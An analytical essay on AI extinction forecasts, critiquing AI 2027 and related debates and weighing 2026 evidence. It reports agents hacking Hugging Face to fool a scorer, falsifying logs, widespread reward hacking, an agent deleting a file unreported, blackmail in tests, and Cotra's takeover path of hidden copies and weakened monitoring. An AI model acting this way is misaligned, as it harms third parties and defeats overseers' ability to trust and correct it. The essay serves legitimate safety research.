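A takeoff model can produce a date for superintelligence, but it doesn't model a catastrophe. Forecasters usually tell a story to explain how fast research could lead to one, and the best known is *AI 2027*. Rodriguez and Cox, who introduced a later scenario by the same team, say that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice-President JD Vance.

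### Writing AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next and wrote the following period, repeating this until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. They drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises (a form of wargame) and comments from more than 100 people. Alexander rewrote the result in a livelier style.

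The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its research during 2027. China steals one of them, and the two countries race. In September OpenBrain finds signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned and sabotaging safety work. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it.

The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims, the American and Chinese systems secretly make a deal, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing, and researchers shut Agent-4 down and build a system whose reasoning they can read. Humanity survives, but Rodriguez and Cox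 describe this outcome as an irreversible concentration of power.

The scenario's two endings aren't necessarily equally likely. The team wrote the race ending without aiming for any particular result. The other ending was harder to write, according to the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes*, because the team was trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has warned about AI for many years. Its post *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) admires the scenario but considers only the race ending realistic, and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other.

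AI 2027 says "Our goal is predictive accuracy" and recommends neither of its two endings. But it also calls the task impossible and compares it to the American military gaming out a war over Taiwan, which is worth doing even if no such war happens. In a separate introduction, Kokotajlo and colleagues hope that the story will "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare. That is a much easier standard to meet, so predictive accuracy is the better one for holding the team to account.

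### The most likely year and the median

The 2027 in the title was the year in which the team thought AI that matches people at everything was most likely to arrive. Their median estimates, the dates by which they thought it had an even chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to the AI Futures Project.

The most likely arrival year in a forecast can be earlier than the median because the AI being forecast can't arrive in the past but could arrive decades late. Suppose a forecaster gives it an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 7% in 2030, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027 and the median is 2030, but the forecaster still sees an 82% chance that the AI won't arrive in 2027.

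A scenario has to be set in a particular year, and the most likely one is a reasonable choice. The team disclosed in a footnote from the start that this year differed from its central estimate. But far more people see the title than the footnote, and anyone who took the year in the title as the central estimate was one to eight years too early by the team's own reckoning.

### Why detail persuades

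Each detail added to a story makes it less likely, because one more thing has to be true, but also makes it more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in a 1983 paper. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked 142 students which was more probable: that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

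Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 of them about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and the geometric mean of their answers was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended, and their geometric mean was 0.47%. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, and they rated the two events together about three times as likely as the break alone, although the combination cannot be more likely.

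*AI 2027* often explains one event by an earlier one. The theft of an AI system explains the race, and the race explains why the committee ignores the warnings about Agent-4. Suppose the scenario's "race" ending requires ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the ones before it have happened. Few readers would object to any single step, but the chance of all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

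The usual reply is that nobody is betting on that exact story. It stands for a family of similar paths, and their probabilities add up. If China never steals Agent-2, for example, a rival American company could supply the pressure to hurry. So the chance of the outcome depends on how often a departure from the story leads to the same place anyway:

| Share of departures that still reach the outcome | Chance of the outcome |
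|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Half | 55% |
| Three quarters | 78% |
| All | 100% |

The reply is correct, so nobody can refute a forecast of catastrophe just by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one story. But the whole argument then depends on the left-hand column, and a story contains no information about that. There is also a family of futures in which people keep control, and those futures count even if nobody has written them down.

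Readers can guard against overrating a detailed scenario by imagining 100 futures and estimating how many are left after each step. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's results suggests that this would help. When they asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made that mistake.

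### One chapter, sentence by sentence

Readers can also check what each sentence of a scenario is based on. The table shows this for the first twelve sentences of the March 2027 chapter, in which OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder. "Model" here means a calculation from assumed inputs.

| What happens | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Three datacentres of Agent-2 copies write training data, two more update the system, and it improves daily (three sentences) | Invention, though companies already train AI on AI-written data |
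| Thousands of automated researchers help to make major advances | Invention |
| One advance lets AI think in a richer form than written text | Invention, developed from a research idea |
| Another lets AI learn more efficiently from its most laborious solutions | Invention, developed from a research idea |
| The new system is Agent-3 | Invention |
| Agent-3 is a fast, cheap superhuman coder | Model (the timelines forecast) |
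| 200,000 copies do the work of 50,000 of the best coders, at 30 times human speed | Model (assumed size of Agent-3 and share of computing power) |
| OpenBrain keeps its human engineers | Invention |
| Skill at choosing experiments has been hard to train, because feedback is slow and data scarce | Data for the reason, invention for the event |
| Algorithms improve four times as fast | Model, with a large element of guesswork |

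Eight of the twelve sentences are invention, three come from models, and one is based partly on data. This is acceptable in a story about the future, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say in their preface that "much of this is guesswork". But precise numbers can look like measurements. According to the website's footnote, each of the 50,000 coders takes about four copies of Agent-3, which fits the total of 200,000. In the PDF version, the figure is eight, which would give 25,000 coders without changing how the story reads.

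A footnote describes the fourfold speed-up as an "uncertain best guess". According to the same footnote, better algorithms have historically supplied about half of AI progress, so a fourfold speed-up in algorithms roughly doubles the overall pace. If computing power keeps growing as before, the overall pace actually rises by a factor of 2.5. The estimate that algorithms supply about half of progress is the closest thing to a measured input in the calculation.

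The scenario's sources also need checking. For the more efficient way of learning, it cites a 2018 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who tried the method on five toy problems and left real-world tasks to future work. The paper shows where the idea came from, but not that it will work on the tasks OpenBrain needs it for.

The scenario offers less support for its claims as the stakes rise. The paragraph in which almost everyone dies has a single footnote, which suggests that perhaps only a few people "actually died" because robots scanned the victims' brains. The team warns in two appendices that its uncertainty grows after 2026 and again in October 2027, but it narrates the whole scenario with equal confidence. A reader who skips the appendices cannot tell which months were calculated and which were imagined.

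### Recht's "design documents"

Recht explains how such a story might come partly true without its writers having any special insight. In his view, science tends to raise new questions, while engineering is about control, and engineers with enough money can make the world match the plan. He therefore calls scenarios like *AI 2027* "design documents" and treats their predictions as performance targets for companies that are receiving trillions of dollars.

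This works well for the March 2027 chapter, because AI companies do intend to automate their own research, and it is easier to predict that a company will do what it has announced than to predict something nobody planned. But many well-funded plans fail or run years late, so saying that this one will succeed by a given month is still a forecast.

The argument doesn't work for the catastrophe, because OpenBrain wants Agent-4 to follow its rules and the disaster happens because the design fails. Recht avoids this problem by saying that the companies want a machine god to rule the Earth, "either by killing us all or making us pets". His only evidence is his claim that they have said so for decades, and he quotes none of them. Executives have said that they want to build superintelligence, but that isn't the same as wanting it to kill anyone.

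Recht also makes a political objection, which doesn't depend on what the companies want. Drawing on the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, he argues that putting numbers on a risk turns a public choice into a technical matter, which shuts out anyone without the right expertise. This objection applies less to a story than to a simulation, because people who can't check a growth equation can still say they don't believe a government committee would behave as the story describes.

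### Scenario planning and checkable claims

Companies and armies have used scenarios for decades, and one of the better arguments for them comes from a critic of p(doom). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a case from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book on scenario planning. Strategists at a large maker of mainframe computers had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but had not thought seriously about what form the computers would take. Even with a perfect forecast, they would not have known whether the power would go into mainframes or into laptops and games consoles. Harford thinks they should have thrown away their graphs and "hired a science-fiction writer".

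That is a good reason to write scenarios, but not to believe any one of them. Planners in the tradition of van der Heijden, who worked at Shell, usually write several contrasting futures and ask whether a plan would survive them all, without needing to know which is most likely. *AI 2027* follows a single storyline until October 2027 and aims to be accurate, so the long history of scenario planning only partly supports it. The team seems to have seen the value of contrast, since it offered prizes for rival scenarios.

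The team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, instead describes what the team thinks should happen, as Rodriguez and Cox explain. In it, the United States and China strike a verified deal, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of safety work. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team was recommending such a "verified slowdown" in July 2026. The 13-year gap between the two scenarios' titles therefore does not mean that the team's forecast has slipped by 13 years.

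The team's other defence is that concrete, dated claims let people find out later who was right. *AI 2027* predicted, for example, that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, by mid-2025, and 80% by early 2026. Such predictions have an advantage over warnings that "AI may soon pose serious dangers", which no event could contradict.

These scores come from the beginning of the story, though, and the most informative claims about the danger come in the middle. In September 2027, for example, an older AI system, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some safety tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using its abilities to do them badly. Researchers could look for this effect in real systems long before 2030. A scenario writer who wants the ending taken seriously could attach numbers to events like this one, as the team did for computer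 chores.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, make a stronger claim but give fewer dates. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training methods like today's will produce AI with strange preferences that nobody chose. It predicts that once such AI is more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI named Sable.

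In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers parables where it needs evidence. They founded Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. In the chapter on why AI would have the wrong aims, they count roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but almost no research on real systems. They ask for a theory that also makes predictions about present AI, so that it could turn out to be wrong, and don't demand a murderous superintelligence as proof.

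In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six real cases that they say fit a theory of "alien drives". They include a Claude model trying to blackmail, another Claude model regularly cheating on programming tasks, and ChatGPT being extremely flattering for a time. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are familiar human failings, and so fit a theory of human drives better.

That reply has the same weakness they complain about, because people have done almost everything at some time, so almost any bad behaviour by AI would count as human. To decide between the two theories, someone would have to name in advance a behaviour that one predicts and the other rules out, and neither side does.

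Barnett and colleagues also say that the theory can't be falsified, yet they count the good behaviour of today's chatbots as evidence against it. If it is evidence against the theory, "can't be falsified" is too strong. Their more careful version is that the theory naturally predicts plotting, that people rarely catch AI plotting, and that Yudkowsky and Soares explain the mismatch away by saying companies train chatbots to seem friendly, so friendliness reveals little about their aims. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague's home-made cookies are poisoned, but nobody has repeatedly trained the colleague to look generous. The explanation could well be right. If it is, friendly chat shouldn't reassure anyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares should say what other observation would.

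Much of the book's case rests on an analogy with evolution, which shaped people to reproduce but ended up with people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can act only on genes, which hold far less information than a brain and none of what it learns, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a network. They think training is more like upbringing, and that a child raised to believe that lending at interest is immoral will reliably come to believe it. This weakens the analogy considerably, but it doesn't establish that training works, since medieval merchants were raised with that belief and still found many ways to charge interest.

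The two sides also disagree about whether engineers will get a second chance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that safety methods can be tested only on AI too weak to kill everyone, but must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so. Their book compares AI to dragons, which will roast their captors whether they grew up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, and argue that there is a long stretch between the two levels of AI. They give the example of Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and say that AI at that level would make mistakes people could see and correct.

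In *AI 2027*, the intermediate period lasts only a few months. People notice the problem during that time, but the committee outvotes those who want to stop. So gradual progress helps only if it is slow enough and people act on what they find. Evidence about takeoff speed can help show whether progress will be slow enough, but not whether people will act.

One commenter on the essay objected that a logical argument doesn't need experiments, especially when the dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems. Logic can establish a conclusion if the premises are true, but the premises here are factual claims about what training does to neural networks, which researchers can study.

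### Predicting the outcome without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares don't present Sable's story as a prediction. They argue that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the details are impossible to predict. An ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, though nobody can say where each molecule will go. An amateur playing the chess program Stockfish can predict that they will lose, but not which moves the program will make.

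If AI is like this, multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one story doesn't measure the danger, because almost every path leads to the same outcome. The bottom row of the earlier table shows this case. This reasoning is also a fair answer to people who reject the danger only because nobody can describe exactly how it would happen.

But the chess prediction is easy because ratings summarise the results of an enormous number of games. Under the standard formula, a player rated 2,000 points below an opponent should score about one point in 100,000 games. The conditions are also known: Stockfish is designed to win, its opponent can't win by switching it off, and both sides start with the same pieces. If Stockfish had to start without its queen, the ordinary ratings would no longer be enough to predict the result, and someone would have to play the games to find out.

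People disagree about whether a superintelligence's aims would be incompatible with human survival, whether anyone could switch it off, and how far intelligence would make up for starting without factories or an army. There are also no past cases to check a forecast against, and no theory of what aims a trained network will have is as well tested as the physics that predicts an ice cube will melt.

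This form of argument has failed before. Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* also contained scenarios, and he told readers that none of them would come true exactly as written. But he was sure that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He expected this however events unfolded, because he thought farming couldn't keep up with population. Harvests grew faster than he expected, and starvation on that scale did not occur.

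The book's argument that the outcome is nearly the same on every path is also hard to reconcile with *AI 2027*, where two committee members changing their minds makes the difference between extinction and survival. MIRI's post is consistent with the argument because it dismisses the scenario's slowdown ending. A reader who finds both the book and the scenario persuasive has to decide which is right about how much such decisions matter.

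### Pinker and Alexander

The longest public argument about such stories began on 20 September 2026, when Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He called formal debates a spectator sport and said that bets should be about verifiable predictions rather than an audience's vote. He repeated that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the one in which AI turns human bodies into paperclips. He also objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity, and argued that any intelligent system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

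Alexander replied on 6 October, partly by holding Pinker to his own standard. In 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would stop failing at simple sums, and in 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. GPT-4 soon managed the sums, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Pinker's predictions have done badly, but they were about what AI would be able to do, and he could be wrong about that and still be right that capable AI won't kill everyone. His point about experiments also holds, because an AI that needs a physical trial has to wait for the result, however clever it is.

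Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens by quoting the passage from *AI 2027* in which drones kill the last survivors in bunkers and submarines. He puts the passage under the heading "Really? Really?", the question Alexander had said he would like to ask after each sentence of Pinker's writing. Pinker also cites Alexander's estimates that AI has between a one in five and a one in three chance of wiping out humanity.

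It is fair to criticize the passage, since the team published it as part of its best guess. But finding the drones ridiculous is a reason to doubt that particular ending. Alexander's estimates cover extinction by any route, which is far more likely than the drone ending alone.

Pinker has a better argument, which Robbins (2026) reports in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire on both men. AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply, and Pinker regards this as insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander answers that people will hand over the power themselves.

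The scenario is useful here because it describes how that could happen. In the race ending, the AI doesn't attack while it still needs people. It first persuades both governments to set up special economic zones, where it directs human workers, and then robots, to build factories. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month, and their economy could double in about a year even without outside trade. The AI starts killing people in 2030, when it can do without human suppliers. Pinker's insurance could therefore run out, but only after a huge industrial expansion that outsiders could see and measure.

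## Evidence for the step from capable AI to catastrophe

A chart of AI ability can be accurate and still give no information about whether AI will harm anyone. The fear of extinction usually rests on a separate argument about misalignment, or AI with unintended aims. The argument has four premises:

1. Capable AI systems will pursue goals persistently, over long periods.
2. Training does not reliably give them the goals their developers want.
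3. Most goals are easier to achieve with more power, so systems with the wrong goals will often seek it.
4. People may be unable to correct or stop such systems.

Together, these assumptions lead to permanent loss of human control. Predicting mass death requires the further assumption that people are in the way of what the systems are doing.

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, examined a version of this argument and judged the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". Hadshar interviewed six existential risk researchers, and several said that experiments were only a small part of why they worried. The case was mostly theoretical in 2023, and much of the evidence that has changed this dates from 2026.

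### The attack on Hugging Face

The most important new evidence came from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents (AI systems that use software tools on their own) on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

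Two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents sent each other over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours the agents had a cheat that produced the right answer to any task. They wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

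Some of Hadshar's interviewees thought that the AI systems of 2023 were not goal-directed enough to seek power in earnest. Newer systems have largely overcome that limitation. The OpenAI agents worked towards one goal for days, divided up the work and kept going when one approach failed. The incident is strong evidence that AI systems can pursue a goal persistently. It doesn't show that the agents had formed a goal unrelated to their task, because they were trying to get a passing score, which is close to what OpenAI had asked for.

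Only a small minority of the agents found the message board, but over 90% of the 533 that were active on it during the attack joined in.

OpenAI chose the period the investigators could study and had the right to remove confidential information, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter objected to these terms and wanted the investigators to have the access that air-crash investigators get.

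### How often AI agents cheat

Hadshar distinguished two ways training can produce the wrong goal. In specification gaming, a system learns the goal its developers wrote down rather than the one they intended. OpenAI rewarded a boat-racing program for hitting targets along the course, and the program went in circles, crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Researchers trained one program on mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese.

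There was already strong evidence of specification gaming in 2023, but most of the clear examples came from toy settings. Reward hacking, its usual form in language models, is now common in realistic work. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using and did not report it.

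The intervals around these rates are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, the estimate is 4.1% and the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

A range this large counts against the strongest version of the second premise, that no known training method can prevent misbehaviour. It supports a weaker version, that companies release models with tendencies they did not intend. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view from its own cybersecurity tests. All five models tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1% over 475 runs each, according to the Chinese report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* finds no clear trend between cheating and ability, and concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. Hadshar cited early signs that more capable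 systems would game their goals more, but these results do not support that.

The rates also depend on how carefully people look. A US government audit found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a popular set of hacking tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models that found a rate of 33.0% when nobody mentioned cheating. Forbidding it lowered the rate to 8.5%, but made four of the models cheat more. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) argues that human and AI judges of cheating can both be unreliable, so it builds detectable ways to cheat into the tasks.

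Reports from ordinary users are harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents and classes 121 of them, or 3.4%, as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and a collection of complaints can't show how often such incidents happen because it leaves out the uses where nothing went wrong.

The evidence on goal misgeneralization has improved much less. As Hadshar pointed out, behaviour alone still cannot show what goal a system has learned. In the most relevant new result, an Anthropic study from August 2026 that Faisal summarises, models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour, so misbehaviour can spread beyond the tasks on which it was learned.

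### How cheating spreads between agents

More than half of the agents that used the OpenAI message board joined the attack, but it isn't clear from the incident whether the board caused them to join. Agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for help in the first place. An experiment can separate these explanations.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent had to submit failing code or report the fault. In most experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat and varied what the other agents saw.

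| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, but that can't explain differences this large. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, and notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

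When Vaid added one sentence to the instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests "is accepted", 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. Vaid's preferred explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission, although a teammate's cheat also shows them a method that works. Breaking a rule because it no longer seems to apply is quite different from secretly pursuing a goal, so the results are less sinister than they look from the 94% figure. But they also mean that a model's behaviour when it works alone is a poor guide to its behaviour in a group.

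The agents' habit of cheating carried over only to a limited extent. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. A takeover would require an aim that persists through such changes of task and agent.

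### Access as a means to a score

The theoretical case for the third premise treats power as whatever keeps more options open. Suppose an AI system must choose between two doors, with one outcome behind the first and nine behind the second. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, its favourite is behind the second door nine times out of ten. Hadshar cites proofs by the researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues that most goals favour keeping options open in this way. The first proofs covered systems that choose perfectly, and later ones covered some that don't.

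The weak point of these proofs is the assumption that goals are chosen at random. Companies don't choose goals that way, and they train models to stop when told to. The proofs show that power is useful for most possible goals, but not how often training produces goals that call for seizing it.

Hadshar found no convincing real-world case of an AI system seeking power. The Hugging Face incident is partly such a case, since agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems and control over some of Hugging Face's servers, in both cases to get a better score. Other details fit badly with the theory that any system would adopt certain goals, such as gaining power. Self-preservation is usually the first example given of such a goal, yet some agents volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs because the results would help the others. The attack also faded once many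 runs had ended and it had produced nothing useful against the scorer. The records from that week do not show the agents trying to build up power for later.

### Noticing and correcting misbehaviour

OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports further cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic saw models break into real organisations during safety tests. In one of these, AISI could not tell to what extent the agent thought it was in a fictional exercise. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that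 agents will stay inside their test environments.

Asking the models afterwards whether they cheated is unreliable. In AISI's tests, they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning works better but misses cases. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of cheating episodes came with an explicit written rationale, but the models AISI tested often cheated without mentioning it.

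The OpenAI agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all of them small tests. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", because their target was the scorer. That is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but it doesn't make the records more trustworthy, because people read the same transcripts as the scorer.

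Some corrections worked. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but the number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning and to 2 after a second warning. The evidence so far shows people noticing problems late. The fourth premise requires that people notice and still cannot stop the system, which did not happen in any of these incidents.

### Lessons from ape language

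In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and a gorilla called Koko learned over 1,000 signs. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest sequence was 16 signs asking for an orange. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

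Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, was repeating these mistakes. They work at AISI and take the danger seriously, which is why they want better evidence for it. They make four criticisms, some of which apply to the newer evidence too:

| Criticism | Example from 2025 or earlier | Does it apply to the evidence of 2026? |
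|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes | GPT-4 lied to a hired worker to get past a website check, but a researcher had suggested hiring one | Less. Gray Swan and AISI report rates over many runs |
| No controls | A study of models hiding their abilities had told them to answer wrongly | Not to Vaid, who changed one line at a time |
| Scenarios that invite the bad act | A test in which a model blackmailed an employee had closed off other ways to meet its goal | In part. Nobody designed the Hugging Face attack, but impossible tasks encouraged it |
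| Loaded language | One paper used the word "pretending" 137 times | Yes |

The last criticism is as strong as before. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, describes "peer altruism" among the OpenAI agents, but the term explains little more than saying that agents helped one another when doing so hurt their own score. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model in a fictional scenario to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one. The comparison fits the blackmail test better than it fits the Hugging Face case, where the company and the break-in were real, although an agent could have thought both were part of an exercise.

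Anthropic has a good reply to the complaint about contrived scenarios, which is that simulated crises are likely to catch behaviour that rarely appears in ordinary testing (VentureBeat, *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*). If a model sabotages its user once in every 100,000 tasks, someone who runs 1,000 ordinary tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but a company whose customers run a million tasks a day would have about ten cases daily. A contrived test can reveal such behaviour before release. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used case studies of this kind to find four more failures, including sabotaged code and help with fraud.

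A contrived test can't show whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in a billion, and forecasts need that rate. Defenders are right that nobody can observe a lethal outcome in advance, but that doesn't excuse weak evidence about the premises leading up to it, because those concern behaviour that researchers can observe.

### The claim that nothing required has happened

El Louadi (2025) makes a harsher criticism in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a response to *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. El Louadi says that none of the phenomena required for the catastrophe had appeared by November 2025, listing "sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, or intractable lethal misalignment". A year later, that claim holds up better for some of the three than for others.

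If METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, a weak form of self-improvement has begun, though it still depends on human researchers. El Louadi's evidence that progress was running out was poor even at the time, because gains on a test must shrink as scores approach 100%. That evidence was a fall in yearly gains on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose.

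The claim about strategic awareness has held up worst. El Louadi wrote that models had shown no autonomous agency, but eight months later hundreds of agents were assigning one another work and planning around what they expected a scorer to check. The claim is still true only if "strategic" means having a long-term plan against people.

Lethal misalignment has still not occurred. El Louadi also says that catastrophic failure rates have fallen "by orders of magnitude year after year", but cites no source. Gray Swan's lowest scores suggest that training can make cheating rare, but AISI observes that developers have known about the problem for more than a year and have not eliminated it.

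El Louadi argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. That absence is informative only if an explosion, were it possible, would probably have happened by now. For most of those years no machine could do any AI research, so we would expect none to have improved itself, whether or not an explosion is possible.

### From cheating to taking power

Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) draws the most alarming conclusion from the incident. Cotra writes that, compared with the reward hacking of six months earlier, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the takeover Cotra describes, agents would first keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. They would then recruit newer models, weaken the monitoring and gradually take over the company's research. By that point, governments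 would depend on the company's systems.

The figure of 50% of the way to a takeover expresses an impression, because no scale exists for measuring that progress. Cotra also makes a checkable prediction that leading agents will probably be capable of setting up such a hidden group by about the end of February 2027. A commenter on the post offers a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and hiding information helped it do so.

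Both readings fit what happened in July, and greater ability won't show which is right. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the incident. It failed every test in AISI's hardest simulated corporate network, but by December GPT-6.2 Astra had completed all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The ability to do harm has grown quickly, but the inclination to cheat has not grown with it on Gray Swan's test, where Astra has the lowest cheating rate.

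Taking power differs from cheating in that the behaviour continues when it no longer helps with the task. Researchers could test for this directly, and stating in advance which results would count for or against the argument would also partly answer the criticism that it is unfalsifiable.

| What to try | Result that would suggest power-seeking | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents solvable tasks in the same setting | They still go after extra access | Agents that first looked for cheats usually had impossible tasks |
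| Let the cheat succeed | They keep and extend their access | Not tested; the attack faded when it stopped being useful |
| Start a fresh agent on a new task | The aim carries over | Little carried over in Vaid's experiments |
| Have people, not a program, check the work | They deceive the people | Rare among the OpenAI agents |

If agents with solvable tasks instead left other systems alone and gave up their access when asked, that would be considerable evidence for the plainer reading.

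Even then, the cause would matter. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so training may have rewarded them for it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outside researchers would need, among other things, permission to rerun the models and search the training data for similar episodes to find the cause. METR also wants models retrained with parts of that data removed. If that eliminated the behaviour, OpenAI would have found a fault it could fix. The second premise would be much harder to dismiss if agents still created message boards without ever having been rewarded for using one.

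## Expert surveys and extinction probabilities

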